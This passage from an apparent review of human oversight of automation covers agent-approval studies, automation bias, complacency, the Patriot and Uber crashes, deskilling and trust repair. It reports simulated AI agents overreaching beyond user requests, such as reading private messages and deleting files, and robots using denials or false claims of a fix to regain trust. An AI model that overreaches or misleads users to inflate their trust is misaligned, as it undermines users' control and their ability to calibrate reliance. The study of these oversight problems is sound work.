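The break-even formula assumes that the operator replaces a rejected output with its opposite, but many organizations handle rejected outputs differently. Suppose the supervisor passes each doubtful label to a colleague, who studies the image carefully and gets 90 per cent of the referred cases right, whatever the machine's label was. Review now corrects the label in 2.7 per cent of all cases and introduces an error in about 0.5 per cent, so accuracy rises to 97.2 per cent. Nearly 8 per cent of the labels need a second look.

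The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight. If accepting a wrong output is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the break-even ratio for a machine with a 5 per cent error rate drops from 19 to 1.9.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents can send messages, spend money and delete files for their users, and many ask for permission first. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people without a software background make these permission decisions. In one condition, 34 participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of email and travel tasks, and had to allow or deny each of its 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages.

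Participants approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions put to them, so they blocked about 60 per cent. They also refused about 6 per cent of the required actions. These rates are close to those of the imaginary drone supervisor. The formula's assumption also holds here, because refusing an action produces the opposite result.

The review helped because 39 per cent of the actions were overreach. If every action had run, 61 per cent would have had the right outcome, and with human approval about 81 per cent did. With the same d and f, however, approval would do more harm than good once overreach fell below about 9 per cent of actions, if allowing a bad action and refusing a good one were equally serious. In practice they rarely are, since a user can repeat a refused calendar request in seconds but may never recover a deleted file.

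Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested step that many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. About a third approved each of the other five actions, which included permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading bank transactions. Participants were not risking their own money or data, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home.

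For another 44 participants, an AI model screened the actions first and referred the ones it did not clear to them. It referred all seven overreaching actions and three of the 11 required ones. Participants then approved 46 per cent of the overreaching actions. On this small set, the model was better at identifying overreach than the people who made the final decision, although blocking everything it referred would have stopped 27 per cent of the required actions.

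Yan also let 35 participants write standing rules for the agent. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that overreached. Participants reported a high sense of control under all three arrangements.

### Automation bias

Operators can miss an error because the machine's answer changes how they read the evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right classification about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced were right only 46 per cent of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82 per cent when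 it was right.

A stricter test compares people who receive wrong advice with people who receive none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals made significantly less accurate diagnoses with wrong AI advice than without AI. According to the article, people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify, so bias may be strongest where the operator has nothing like the church tower to check against.

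Warning people about machine errors doesn't reliably stop those errors from misleading them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

### Complacency and loss of vigilance

Researchers use "complacency" to mean inadequate monitoring of a machine that usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automated system dealt with engine faults and occasionally missed one. When the system's reliability stayed constant, participants caught about 33 per cent of its failures. When its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes, they caught about 82 per cent. Participants whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all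 the failures, so the low figure reflects where busy people put their attention rather than an inability to see the faults.

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, declines over time even when people have no reliable machine to rely on. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in small regular steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and between 26 and 28 per cent in each of the next three half hours. Short shifts reduce this decline, but they do less to prevent the complacency that operators develop when a machine has a good record.

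Operators also tend to detect a smaller share of failures when failures are rare. As a machine improves, d therefore tends to fall, even though its reviewers need a higher ratio of d to f to break even.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March, and both crew members died. According to the official British accident summary, quoted by The Register (2004), the Patriot had wrongly identified the Tornado as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. In April, the system classified a US Navy fighter as a ballistic missile, and a Patriot shot it down, killing the pilot.

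The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. This suited heavy missile attacks, which leave little time for discussion. But the 30-day campaign involved only nine attacking ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights.

With so many friendly flights, even rare mistakes can make up a large share of the alarms. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on one flight in 10,000, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside nine real ones. Patriots actually engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of these 11 targets were friendly. An operator deciding whether to believe the label "missile" needs to know what share of those labels are wrong, and this can be thousands of times higher than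 the error rate per flight.

The Patriot operators had little evidence they could use to correct the software. Their control station displayed the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The radio system meant to identify friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Communication was also weak, and the Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The crew that shot down the Tornado had about 60 seconds to decide, as The Times reported in *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

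Some context might have helped the operators. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British because the coalition controlled the sky. This was a good reason to doubt an alarm about an enemy aircraft, but these alarms were for missiles, and real missiles were arriving. The Patriots engaged all nine, and none damaged coalition forces. Rejecting every alarm would have saved three airmen but exposed many other people to the missiles.

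The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control, and fixing the identification system and communication links. More authority alone would not have helped operators tell a Tornado from a missile.

### Short takeover time and the Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and camera footage.

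The car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle, and it discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed. As a result, it did not predict that she would cross the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause was supposed to let the operator take over, but the car sounded no alert until the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

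The operator was streaming a video on a phone and had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The last glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond.

That is enough time for many drivers to take over, but not by a wide margin. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from an automated car. Drivers holding a phone or another device took longer. Most of these drivers were responding to an alert, but the operator in Tempe had to notice the danger without one.

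The operator had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times, so the operator had ample opportunity to become complacent. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also installed cameras facing the operators, but supervisors told investigators they rarely reviewed the videos. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

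The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could have been a better safeguard than the operator, but Uber had switched it off during autonomous driving because the radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

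### Loss of skill

Bainbridge's warning that operators lose skills they don't use has been tested directly in colonoscopy, where software can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures that Polish doctors carried out without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Sánchez sees this drop as a reason for further research, because other changes over the same period could also have caused it.

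A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
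|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group's performance between the first period and the last, so there was no clear evidence that the doctors had lost skill or kept what they had gained.

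The trial is reassuring about short exposure, but it doesn't rule out a moderate fall in detection. For the experienced doctors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp ran from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28 to about 23 per cent. Most of the doctors used the software for only about 100 procedures, and some of the inexperienced ones did very few procedures afterwards. The results may not apply to operators who rely on a machine for years.

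### Whether the pair does better than either alone

The most encouraging early evidence that operators notice machine errors came from child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a computer's risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had made the computer show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They hadn't been told about the fault, but they could read the case records and the caller's allegations. The result shows that people can be selective about following a machine's recommendations when they have other evidence. It doesn't show that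 their decisions were better for the children, because the researchers compared the displayed scores with corrected scores, not with what later happened to each child.

Laboratory results were less favourable. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. One possible reason, based on the break-even formula, is that a stronger AI makes few errors, so an ordinary reviewer makes more false rejections than corrections.

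Those experiments used older systems, and newer results depend heavily on the task. In a trial of diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent.

AI support has worked better in breast screening. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard reading by two radiologists, and the reading workload fell by 44 per cent. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. The trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

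*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists usually identified clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in the responses of a model called AMIE. They reported such hallucinations in 6.5 per cent of responses, and the cardiologists and the model together made fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were easy to check, such as a feature that was missing from the heart scan report. Because the 6.5 per cent figure comes from the cardiologists, it may leave out hallucinations that none of them noticed.

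Expertise affects how much people gain from a machine's help as well as how well they notice its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the improvement. The people who benefit most from a machine's help may therefore also be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

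### Confidence displays

A confidence display can help an operator decide where to look. For example, the earlier classifier, which is wrong 5 per cent of the time, might mark a tenth of its labels as doubtful, with errors in 30 per cent of those and about 2 per cent of the rest. The break-even ratio for the doubtful labels would then be only 2.3. The supervisor with d at 60 per cent and f at 5 per cent, who lowered accuracy by reviewing every label, would raise it to about 96.5 per cent by reviewing only the doubtful ones.

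The gain depends on the machine assigning low confidence to its wrong outputs, which it may not do in unfamiliar conditions. Cancro and colleagues point out that researchers use "confidence" to mean different things, including how often the machine was right in similar cases and how closely the present case resembles its training data. The truck-and-tank classifier might have an excellent record, yet its output would deserve no confidence when the object is a combine harvester. An operator who sees only the machine's record could be more easily misled than one who sees neither measure.

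According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), studies of confidence scores and of operator training have found inconsistent benefits. For certain tasks, people did better when they had to choose from a short list of possible answers offered by the machine. Restricting their choice in this way limits the damage from a mistaken override, provided the right answer is on the list.

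Accurate information about a machine may change operators' trust in it more than their performance. In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), 161 students supervised four simulated drones that labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy, and could check a photograph before accepting a label. For some students, one drone was right only 70 per cent of the time and the other three were always right. Students who received no information about accuracy trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often. Those who knew each drone's accuracy and got feedback after every response gave the unreliable drone a lower trust rating, but their labelling was only slightly more accurate.

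### Run-time trust monitors

A trust monitor estimates how much an operator trusts a machine as they work together, compares this with an estimate of how trustworthy the machine is, and intervenes if the two diverge. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built one for a chatbot and tried it with 15 people doing hiring, financial or legal tasks. The estimate of human trust came mostly from whether participants accepted the chatbot's answers, and partly from their ratings. Both estimates ran from 0 to 1, and if they differed by more than a threshold of between 0.06 and 0.08, depending on the task, the monitor displayed a warning or changed the chatbot's instructions.

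Participants often failed to react when the chatbot got worse. Their estimated trust stayed the same after 16 of 25 degradations, most of which the researchers had introduced deliberately. When participants trusted the chatbot too much, a written warning alone left their estimated trust unchanged in 21 of 26 cases.

Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap between the participant's trust and the machine's score in all six cases of excessive trust. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the monitor raised the machine's score for every correction. That rise narrowed the gap, and in three of the six cases the participant's trust rose too. Additional explanations narrowed the gap in only one of four such cases. They tended to raise the participant's trust, which was already too high, without changing the machine's score.

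The monitor also had a poor starting point. It took the chatbot's first score, 0.925, from a general knowledge test of the underlying language model, so it classed every participant as trusting the chatbot too little before the chatbot had answered any questions about the task. After that, the score changed only when a hidden observer recorded a flaw or an improvement. If a participant spotted an error that the observer had missed, the monitor could treat the participant's justified loss of trust as a mistake. Without such an observer, a monitor would need another independent way to find the chatbot's errors.

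## How trust falls and recovers after a failure

Researchers long measured trust in automation with a single questionnaire at the end of an experiment. Two operators can give the same rating even though one has just lost confidence in the machine and the other has been slowly gaining it. To find out how a failure affects trust and for how long, researchers have to ask operators repeatedly while they use the machine.

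### Trust in a simulated pasteurization plant

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes an experiment, published by Lee and Moray in 1992, that measured trust before and after equipment faults. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days, including ten for training, and rated their trust after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

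*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reported four experiments with a plant of this kind. Even a temporary fault affected trust over several trials. Lee and Moray therefore modelled trust as a time series, in which current trust depends on previous trust, the plant's output and whether a fault has just occurred.

In 1994 Lee and Moray reported that operators tended to use the automatic controllers when they trusted them more than their own ability to do the job by hand, and manual control when the reverse was true. In Lee's experiments, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's general leaning accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much people used the three controllers. Operators also monitored a controller more often when they did not trust it.

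A failure may therefore reduce trust without changing who controls the machine. An operator whose manual skills have faded, as Bainbridge described, may keep using an automatic controller they distrust because they trust themselves even less.

### Three regularities

Yang and colleagues describe three patterns in how trust changes. Continuity means trust at one moment depends heavily on trust the moment before. Negativity bias means a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. Stabilization means trust settles as a person gains experience with the same machine.

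Lee and Moray's participants saw only two faults, so Yang and colleagues tested how people react when failures are common. They showed 75 participants 150 pictures and then 40 pairs, each with one picture from the original set. For each pair, participants picked the picture they remembered, saw an automated aid's recommendation and then made a final choice. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. After learning whether their final choice was correct, participants rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

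| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Participants who had chosen correctly and then received bad advice lost less trust if they ignored the advice than if they followed it, even though the aid was equally wrong in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias. Supervisors who correct a drone's labeling errors in time may similarly lose less trust in the drone than those who discover the errors after they have caused harm, although the classifier is no more reliable.

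The size of these changes did not depend significantly on how reliable the aid was. Trust after the last trial was higher for the more reliable aids, averaging 57, 74 and 82 for those that were right 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time, because the less reliable aids gave people more occasions to lose trust.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* suggests why failures affect trust more than successes do. People with high trust expect a machine's recommendations to be close to the truth, so a single bad one contradicts that expectation. People with low trust expect the recommendations to vary, so accurate ones don't surprise them.

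It can be reasonable to give a failure more weight than a success. Suppose a supervisor thinks a drone's classifier is either working properly, with an error rate of 1 per cent, or faulty, with an error rate of 20 per cent. A faulty classifier is 20 times as likely as a working one to produce a wrong label, but a working one is only about 1.24 times as likely to produce a correct label. The supervisor would therefore need about 14 correct labels to offset one wrong one. Calling this a "bias" is a little unfair to operators, at least when a healthy machine rarely fails.

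The display also affects how trust changes. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* reports that trust carried over less from one trial to the next when an AI system for checking pills showed how uncertain it was. The pharmacists seem to have judged each case more on its own merits. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, studied 50 licensed pharmacists using such a system. When the AI rejected a correctly filled bottle, trust fell about two points further if its advice appeared only after the pharmacist accepted the bottle than if it was on the screen from the start.

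In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust fell after a series of error-free trials and rose after a series that contained failures. This reversal of the usual pattern surprised the researchers.

### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned the three regularities into a formula. Their model represents a person's trust as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, set its shape, and its average is the predicted level of trust:

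trust = a/(a + b)

The number a stands for good experience and b for bad. Each success increases a by a fixed amount s, and each failure increases b by a fixed amount f, which is usually larger than s. The starting values of a and b describe the person's attitude before using the machine, so the model has four parameters for each person.

Suppose a supervisor starts with a = 18 and b = 2, which gives a trust of 18/20, or 0.90. Each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 5 to b. One failure reduces trust to 18/25, or 0.72. The next success raises it only to 19/26, or 0.73. Trust reaches 0.80 after ten successes in a row and 0.84 after 20. It takes 45 to return to 0.90 (63/70).

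Trust returns to its old level when a and b are back in their old ratio, so the number of successes needed after one failure is

(a/b) × (f/s)

where a and b are the values before the failure. With f/s = 5, as in the example, the table shows how this number grows with the initial level of trust.

| Trust before the failure | Successes needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 45 |
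| 0.99 | 495 |

Long experience makes the fall in trust smaller but doesn't shorten the recovery. A supervisor with a = 180 and b = 20 also has a trust of 0.90, and a failure reduces it only to 0.88. Returning to 0.90 still takes 45 successes, because each success also raises trust by less.

If the machine succeeds with a constant probability r, trust eventually settles at

rs/(rs + (1 − r)f)

With equal weights for success and failure, trust settles at r, the machine's success rate. With a weight of 5 for failure and 1 for success, trust in a machine that succeeds 90 per cent of the time settles at 0.64. Trust ratings aren't probabilities, so this rating doesn't show that the supervisor expects success only 64 per cent of the time, which would be poor calibration. Someone may reasonably give a low rating to a machine whose rare failures have serious consequences.

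Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each worked with four simulated drones. They steered the drones with a joystick while using an imperfect detector to help them look for threats in the drones' images, and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model learned typical weights from 38 people, then predicted the remaining person's ratings using that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of Lee and Moray's time-series model had an error of 0.101, but Guo and Yang had given it only the drones' record of successes and failures.

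The weights vary widely between experiments. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, fitted the model to 130 people and found average weights of 1.64 for a success and 2.57 for a failure. For the 91 people whom the model described best, the average weight was slightly larger for successes (2.21) than for failures (1.88). A failure would still have moved their trust more than a success, because a single step up is small when trust is above one half. But with this group's average values, one or two successes would make up for a failure. The example required 45 successes because initial trust was high and failure had a heavy weight.

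The model also holds the machine's ability constant, so it cannot represent a repair. If engineers fixed the drone's classifier the night after the failure, b would stay at 7 and the model would still predict a recovery over 45 successes. A supervisor who knew about the fix might reasonably discount the old failure, but should not do so after hearing only that a fix was planned. The number of successes that would justify relying on the machine again depends on its reliability rather than on the operator's feelings.

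### Three types of people

Guo and Yang noticed that some of their 39 participants did not behave as the model predicted. They sorted the participants into three types, based on their average level of trust (on a logarithmic scale) and how far their ratings departed from the predictions. "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high trust, which responded to the drones' performance and then settled. The trust of "oscillators" swung widely from trial to trial, and "disbelievers" hardly trusted the drones at any point.

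Chung and Yang found the same types in a similar task with a detector that was right only 62 to 70 per cent of the time. In each trial, participants could check the drones' images for a threat or follow the detector without looking. Checking took time away from a second task of keeping a drifting circle on a target.

| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 91 | 25 | 14 |
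| Trials in which they checked the images | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| Trials in which they followed the detector blindly | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Tracking score, out of 1,000 | 695 | 562 | 712 |
| Threat detection score, out of 500 | 387 | 402 | 375 |

Because of their extra checking, the disbelievers scored about 130 points lower in the tracking task than the Bayesian decision makers, and their detection scores were not significantly better. They were also more confident in their own performance, which fits Lee and Moray's finding that people rely on whichever they trust more, the machine or themselves. Disbelievers gave failures an average weight of 6.48 and successes only 0.43, so a run of successes by the detector did very little to raise their trust.

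Chung and Yang used personality and attitude questionnaires to predict each person's type before the task, and were right 70 per cent of the time. Guessing that everyone was a Bayesian decision maker would have been just as accurate, because 91 of the 130 people were, but it would never have identified a disbeliever or an oscillator.

*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the same types again when 45 people searched 100 simulated houses with advice from a drone. However, Yang worked on all three studies, and all three grouped people by the same two measures. One of those measures is the model's own prediction error, so people are classed as "oscillators" partly because the model predicts them badly. Independent researchers using other measures might divide people differently.

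### Recovery in a simulated car

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) studied how drivers' trust in an automated car changes. They put 40 people in a simulator with a car that drove itself on a motorway. The drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. Each completed three drives of about 15 minutes and rated their trust in the system eight times per drive, on a scale from 1 to 7. Eye-tracking glasses recorded how much of the time they watched the road.

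In the third drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. This happened near the beginning of the drive for half the drivers and near the end for the other half. Trust fell immediately, by an average of 31 per cent after an early failure and 35 per cent after a late one.

Ebinger and colleagues followed the recovery in the 20 drivers whose car failed early, since the others had little driving time left. Ten seconds after the second failure ended, these drivers' trust was already rising, and it recovered fully before the drive was over. The drivers also watched the road more when the car swerved, but soon returned to their earlier habits. Trust took longer to recover than to fall, but the researchers found no such difference between the rise and fall in monitoring. A driver may therefore go back to watching videos while still reporting reduced trust.

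The timing of the failure made no significant difference. Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on this, which Ebinger and colleagues think came from how trust was measured. A questionnaire at the end of a session makes a late failure look worse, because trust has had less time to recover. Adding up ratings from the whole session instead makes an early failure look worse, because the session includes more of the low ratings that follow it. Ebinger and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing the ratings just before and just after the failure. With 20 drivers in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The results are consistent with an early failure reducing trust by anywhere from about 19 percentage points less than a late one to 12 points more.

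Drivers in the study by Ebinger and colleagues regained full trust within about 11 minutes in a car that had twice left its lane, without any evidence about the cause. The researchers suggest helping drivers regain trust sooner, so that they don't lose the benefits of automation while it is working. That may be right for a car with a temporary fault, and the researchers knew that this car would not swerve again. The drivers didn't know that, and on a real road, where a fault could return, the same recovery could be a mistake.

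Drivers did respond sensibly to visible risk. In another drive, with heavy rain, slight swerves and money apparently at stake, average trust was 3.8, compared with 5.7 in the low-risk drive. Drivers took control about three times instead of once, and looked at the video 27 per cent of the time instead of 42 per cent. The riskier drive always came after the low-risk one, but practice with an automated system usually increases trust, so the order is unlikely to explain the fall.

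### Messages meant to repair trust

Designers can try to speed up recovery by having the machine display a message after a failure. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists apologies, explanations, denials and promises as common types. After a drone mislabels a farm truck, its software could display an apology, an explanation that dust had covered the lens, a denial that blames an outdated database or a promise that the mistake will not happen again.

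Messages meant to repair trust have little effect on average. A meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). Each study compared a repair message with no repair. The messages increased trust by a small but statistically significant amount, and apologies and explanations worked best. Esterwood called the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

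An average over 22 studies may hide cases where messages work well and cases where they backfire. Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, complained that researchers were testing more and more combinations of messages and machines without a theory to predict the results. The effect of repeated failures does seem clear. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as failures accumulate, and a robot loses more trust by breaking a promise than by failing again after a simpler message.

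In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a delivery robot rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success and fell to 57.0 after a failure. Its expressions and apology made participants feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. After one failure, 90 per cent were still willing to try again, and after two, 63 per cent were.

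### The delivery robot and the firefighting robot

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, compared four kinds of message in a simulated hospital, giving participants one each time a robot failed a delivery it made alone. In each of 60 trials, participants chose between letting the robot deliver medicine on its own and steering it by remote control, and then did a counting task. The robot succeeded in 75 per cent of the deliveries it made alone.

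Mangalindan and colleagues used a model in which trust is either high or low to analyse the choices of 16 people. The model estimates how likely trust is to change after each event.

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |
| Failure with a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure with a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure with an apology and a promise | 67% | 4% |
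| Failure with a denial | 88% | 0% |

Denials were best at preventing a loss of trust, and long explanations were best at restoring trust already lost. One successful delivery was still twice as likely to restore trust as the best message. The experiment had only 16 participants, so the differences between messages may partly reflect chance. Every failure also came with a message, so the experiment can't show whether any of the messages worked better than no message.

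People can also lose trust in a robot that has not made a mistake. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot partner they needed to put out some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot did not come when called, because it was helping someone leave the building. It became available again after 30 seconds. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy", while the others saw an explanation that mentioned the evacuation.

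On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust fell from 8.1 to 4.3 with the short message and from 8.0 to 4.7 with the explanation, so the explanation did little to reduce the initial drop. But by the end of the game, trust had recovered to 7.9 with the explanation and only 6.2 with the short message.

Trust still fell on a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, by 6.4 points with the short message and 5.8 points with the explanation. Webb and colleagues emphasize that only the fall with the short message was statistically significant, but the two falls are nearly the same size. The explanation helped players regain trust during the game but may have done less for their overall opinion of the robot.

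### Errors and choices

In the firefighting game, the robot put another person's safety ahead of the player's request. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, studied a less sympathetic choice. Participants in a simulated military mission followed a robot or virtual human partner that was supposed to warn them of danger. After the participants ran into a hazard, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk.

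Kox and colleagues measured three aspects of trustworthiness: ability, benevolence (concern for the other person) and integrity. All three recovered when the partner explained the failure as an error, but only perceived ability recovered when the partner explained it as a choice. The results did not differ between robot and human partners.

People have good reason to treat the two explanations differently. A missed threat may be bad luck, or a fault that a better sensor would fix, but participants can infer from a deliberate trade-off what the partner is likely to do the next time speed and safety conflict. If they disagree with that priority, they have reason to keep their trust low. The firefighting players, by contrast, learned that the robot had left them waiting for a purpose most people would accept, and their ratings of its integrity went up. Whether an explanation restores trust may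 therefore depend on whether people approve of the reason, although neither experiment tested this directly.

### Raising trust without raising reliability

Pak and Rovira define trust repair as an act by an autonomous system that aims to increase trust after it has been lost. By that definition, a message displayed after a failure can succeed even if the operator was right to lose trust. The message changes the operator's beliefs but not the machine, so if the operator's trust already matched the machine's reliability, a successful message will raise that trust too high.

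The delivery experiment shows how this could go wrong. Participants earned 50 points when the robot delivered the medicine on its own and lost 100 when it failed. Steering it themselves always earned 30. With a success rate of 75 per cent, sending the robot alone was worth an average of

0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points

so participants gave up 17.5 points on average each time they relied on it. The robot would have had to succeed about 87 per cent of the time to match manual delivery. Yet people with high trust sent it alone on all the simple deliveries and 91 per cent of the complex ones, compared with 51 and 46 per cent for people with low trust. Apart from the effort of steering, which the points did not reflect, low trust led to better decisions. A message that kept trust high would have kept people making the more expensive choice.

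Some of the messages were also misleading. One of the long explanations said that a staff member had cleaned the robot's cameras and that the problem would not happen again, but the success rate stayed at 75 per cent throughout. Denials preserved trust best, so a designer who judged messages only by their effect on trust would have reason to use them even when the robot was at fault. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against shifting blame in this way.

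Guo and Yang suggest that a home robot could use a trust recovery strategy when it detects an unexpected decline in its owner's trust. The robot could wrongly treat a justified loss of trust as an error, as could the chatbot monitor that Ding and colleagues built.

The objection is weaker when trust has fallen too far. The supervisor in the Beta example would settle at a trust of 0.64 in a machine that works 90 per cent of the time, and might waste hours checking correct labels. An accurate message could help then. An explanation that dust had covered the drone's lens would also let the supervisor check labels more carefully in dusty places and accept them elsewhere. That would make trust more specific, in Lee and See's sense, instead of just higher. But *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* warns that explanations can increase misplaced confidence, depending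 on their design and timing and on the user.

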